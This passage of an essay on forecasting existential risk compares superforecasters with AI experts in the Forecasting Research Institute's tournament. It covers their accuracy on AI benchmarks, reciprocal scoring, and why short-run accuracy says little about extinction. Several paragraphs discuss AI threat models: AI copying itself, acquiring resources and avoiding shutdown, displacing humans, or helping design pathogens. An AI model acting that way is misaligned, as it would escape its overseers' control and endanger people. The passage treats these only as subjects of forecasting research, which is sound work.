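Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. If they count as a single result, the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI progress are only between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1. The results also concern how fast AI improves, which is a different question from how many people it will kill.

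The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. AI experts may have understood their technology better, or they may share an optimism about new technology that proved right for AI because it happened to advance quickly.

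The Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. Its summary has no separate AI score for the tournament's nuclear, biological and climate specialists, so we can't tell from it whether they predicted AI progress as well as the AI experts did. Even an exact score might be weak evidence, because participants had to answer only a random selection of the shorter-term questions, and few of these specialists may have answered any given question about AI.

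Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that existing trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trends. This is a reason to trust a group's median more than any one famous person's p(doom), whichever group one prefers.

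### Why short-run accuracy says little about extinction

The Institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason is that optimists and pessimists made similar short-run forecasts. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about AI's near future than about its risks. If two people both expect a benchmark score of 70%, the actual score can't show which of them is right about extinction.

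Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve won't help much either. The AI experts' median implies a 97% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. Survival until then would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, so someone who started out equally confident in both estimates would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'. Survival to 2030 would make practically no difference, because both groups considered extinction by then extremely unlikely.

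Asking more short-run questions could at least show who understands AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers of LEAP say they look forward to identifying the panel's most accurate forecasters and seeing what else those forecasters believe. Economists on the panel answer the same questions as computer scientists, so it could provide a track record on AI for one group of outside scientists. But the panel will probably not show whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust unless its members disagree more about the near future than the tournament's participants did.

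### Predicting what other people will say

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why this might also reward good judgment about the world. Suppose organisers randomly split a pool of very accurate forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each team for predicting the other's median. A team that expects the other to study the question carefully should do the same, because its best guess at the truth is also its best guess at the other team's answer. The scheme fails if the teams collude, or if everyone saves effort by choosing an obvious number such as 5%. The researchers therefore recommend treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies" for real accuracy.

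They had some evidence that it works. In an experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez, 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. But superforecasters are known to be good at short-run questions, so their answers were likely to be close to the truth. Nobody knows whether their answers about extinction are too.

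The Forecasting Research Institute reported that tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For example, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, but the median was 3% among the fifth of AI experts who best predicted others' answers. That group included only about six people.

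Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known how their friends think. Their better scores may therefore not be a reason to prefer their low estimates.

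The link between good scores and low estimates could also have a simpler explanation, which is that people often assume others think as they do. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.38% and two participants each assume that everyone agrees with them. The one who believes 0.3% will predict the median almost perfectly and the one who believes 20% will be far off, although neither has shown any insight into AI. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

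The same researchers found that the most worried participants gave unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. This may well be true of some participants, but an unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would give the same pattern of answers. The same bias could also affect sceptics, whose forecasts for 2100 are just as unlikely to embarrass them soon.

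### People who worry about everything

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of machine learning can't easily explain this, because it doesn't help a person estimate how likely India and Pakistan are to fight.

Karger thinks many people have an underlying belief about how fragile the world is. Someone who expects governments to respond badly to a crisis will see more danger in pandemics, nuclear standoffs and powerful AI systems. Karger would like to test this by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those who think it came very close are also the most worried about AI, part of the disagreement about AI comes from disagreement about history and human institutions.

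Karger also raised a less psychological explanation. A participant who expects AI to help people design viruses, or to make nuclear war more likely, should raise all three estimates because of AI alone. A high estimate for biological risk might then follow from knowledge of AI. The correlation can't separate these explanations, and both probably contribute.

When interpreting estimates from scientists outside machine learning, their general outlook matters because their training may have shaped it. A climate scientist who has watched governments miss targets for decades might expect them to mishandle AI too. That scientist's high estimate of AI risk would be useful evidence about governments, but would reveal little about AI. An engineer who has seen safety rules make flying steadily safer could similarly reach a low estimate.

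### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Critics of the tournament complained that its participants had too many topics to cover and that the discussion was often poor. One superforecaster said many others had dismissed recent AI progress as hype and it was hard to get them to look closely. Another participant thought most of the participants who were worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Such complaints were one reason the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a project on AI alone. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people who were worried about it.

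Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts from the tournament. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between them doesn't measure how far apart whole professions are. The project is more useful for learning why the participants disagreed.

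During the debate, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate itself contributed little to even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

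Field's suggestion that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity with AI safety research doesn't fit these sceptics well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, and each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to around 1%, which would still leave them far below the worried group.

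Several such events together might change people's minds more than the project could measure, since it considered the questions one at a time. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. For both sides, one of the most informative signs was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks participants would mostly take this as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though some might just be following their peers.

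The two sides largely agreed about how likely powerful AI was. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require people.

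The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and saw no reason why a more intelligent newcomer should be safer for us. A physicist or historian could reasonably have a view on which starting point is better, because neither is a claim about machine learning.

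### Whose knowledge counts for more

The case for trusting AI researchers is that their field is changing so quickly that only people close to it can keep up. Their better forecasts of the four AI results support this. But even they gave olympiad gold less than a 9% chance, and predicting test scores is very different from predicting deaths. The climate specialists' forecasts also show that people who know a technology well can expect too much of it. An AI researcher may correctly predict that a system will be extremely capable but misjudge how much harm it could do to eight billion people with armies, laboratories and governments.

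Superforecasters have practice in weighing conflicting arguments and turning them into probabilities, and in the tournament they could read the AI experts' reasons before settling on a number. If those reasons were convincing, they would probably have persuaded more superforecasters. The counterargument is that superforecasters have proven their skill mostly on events with many precedents. Assuming that things will go on much as before usually works well for them, but it would also lead them to underestimate a technology that broke with the past, as they did with AI. There is very little evidence that anyone, including superforecasters, can reliably tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

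The true risk need not lie between the two groups' estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not join the tournament because they thought the risks weren't real. Karger also suggested that some of the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. If so, views in both professions extend further than the published medians suggest. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction.

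Scientists in other fields have a different kind of relevant expertise, because most scenarios in which AI kills people involve their subjects. One team in the tournament doubted that an AI could design and spread a deadly new pathogen without extensive laboratory work. Another expected the major military powers to fight back long before an AI controlled enough mines and factories to no longer need people. A microbiologist and a defence analyst are better placed to judge these points than someone who trains language models.

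An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI researcher sees a 40% chance that AI will surpass humans this century, a 50% chance that such a system would try to destroy humanity or help someone else to, and a 15% chance that the attempt would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 3%, the same as the AI experts' median in the tournament. If a biosecurity specialist who agrees completely with the researcher about AI argues successfully that the last figure should be 2%, the researcher's total falls to 0.4%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median.

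The main objection is that outside experts know what is difficult for *people*. A biologist may be right that a weapon would take any skilled human team ten years, but an AI that can do years of research in days might need far less time. Each specialist also knows only some of the routes to disaster, and ruling out an engineered plague does not rule out a war. Even so, biologists could use their expertise to estimate how hard a particular task would be with the help of an AI that had specified capabilities. In most surveys, respondents have instead been asked for one overall probability, which also requires biologists to guess how quickly AI will improve and whether anyone will be able to control it.
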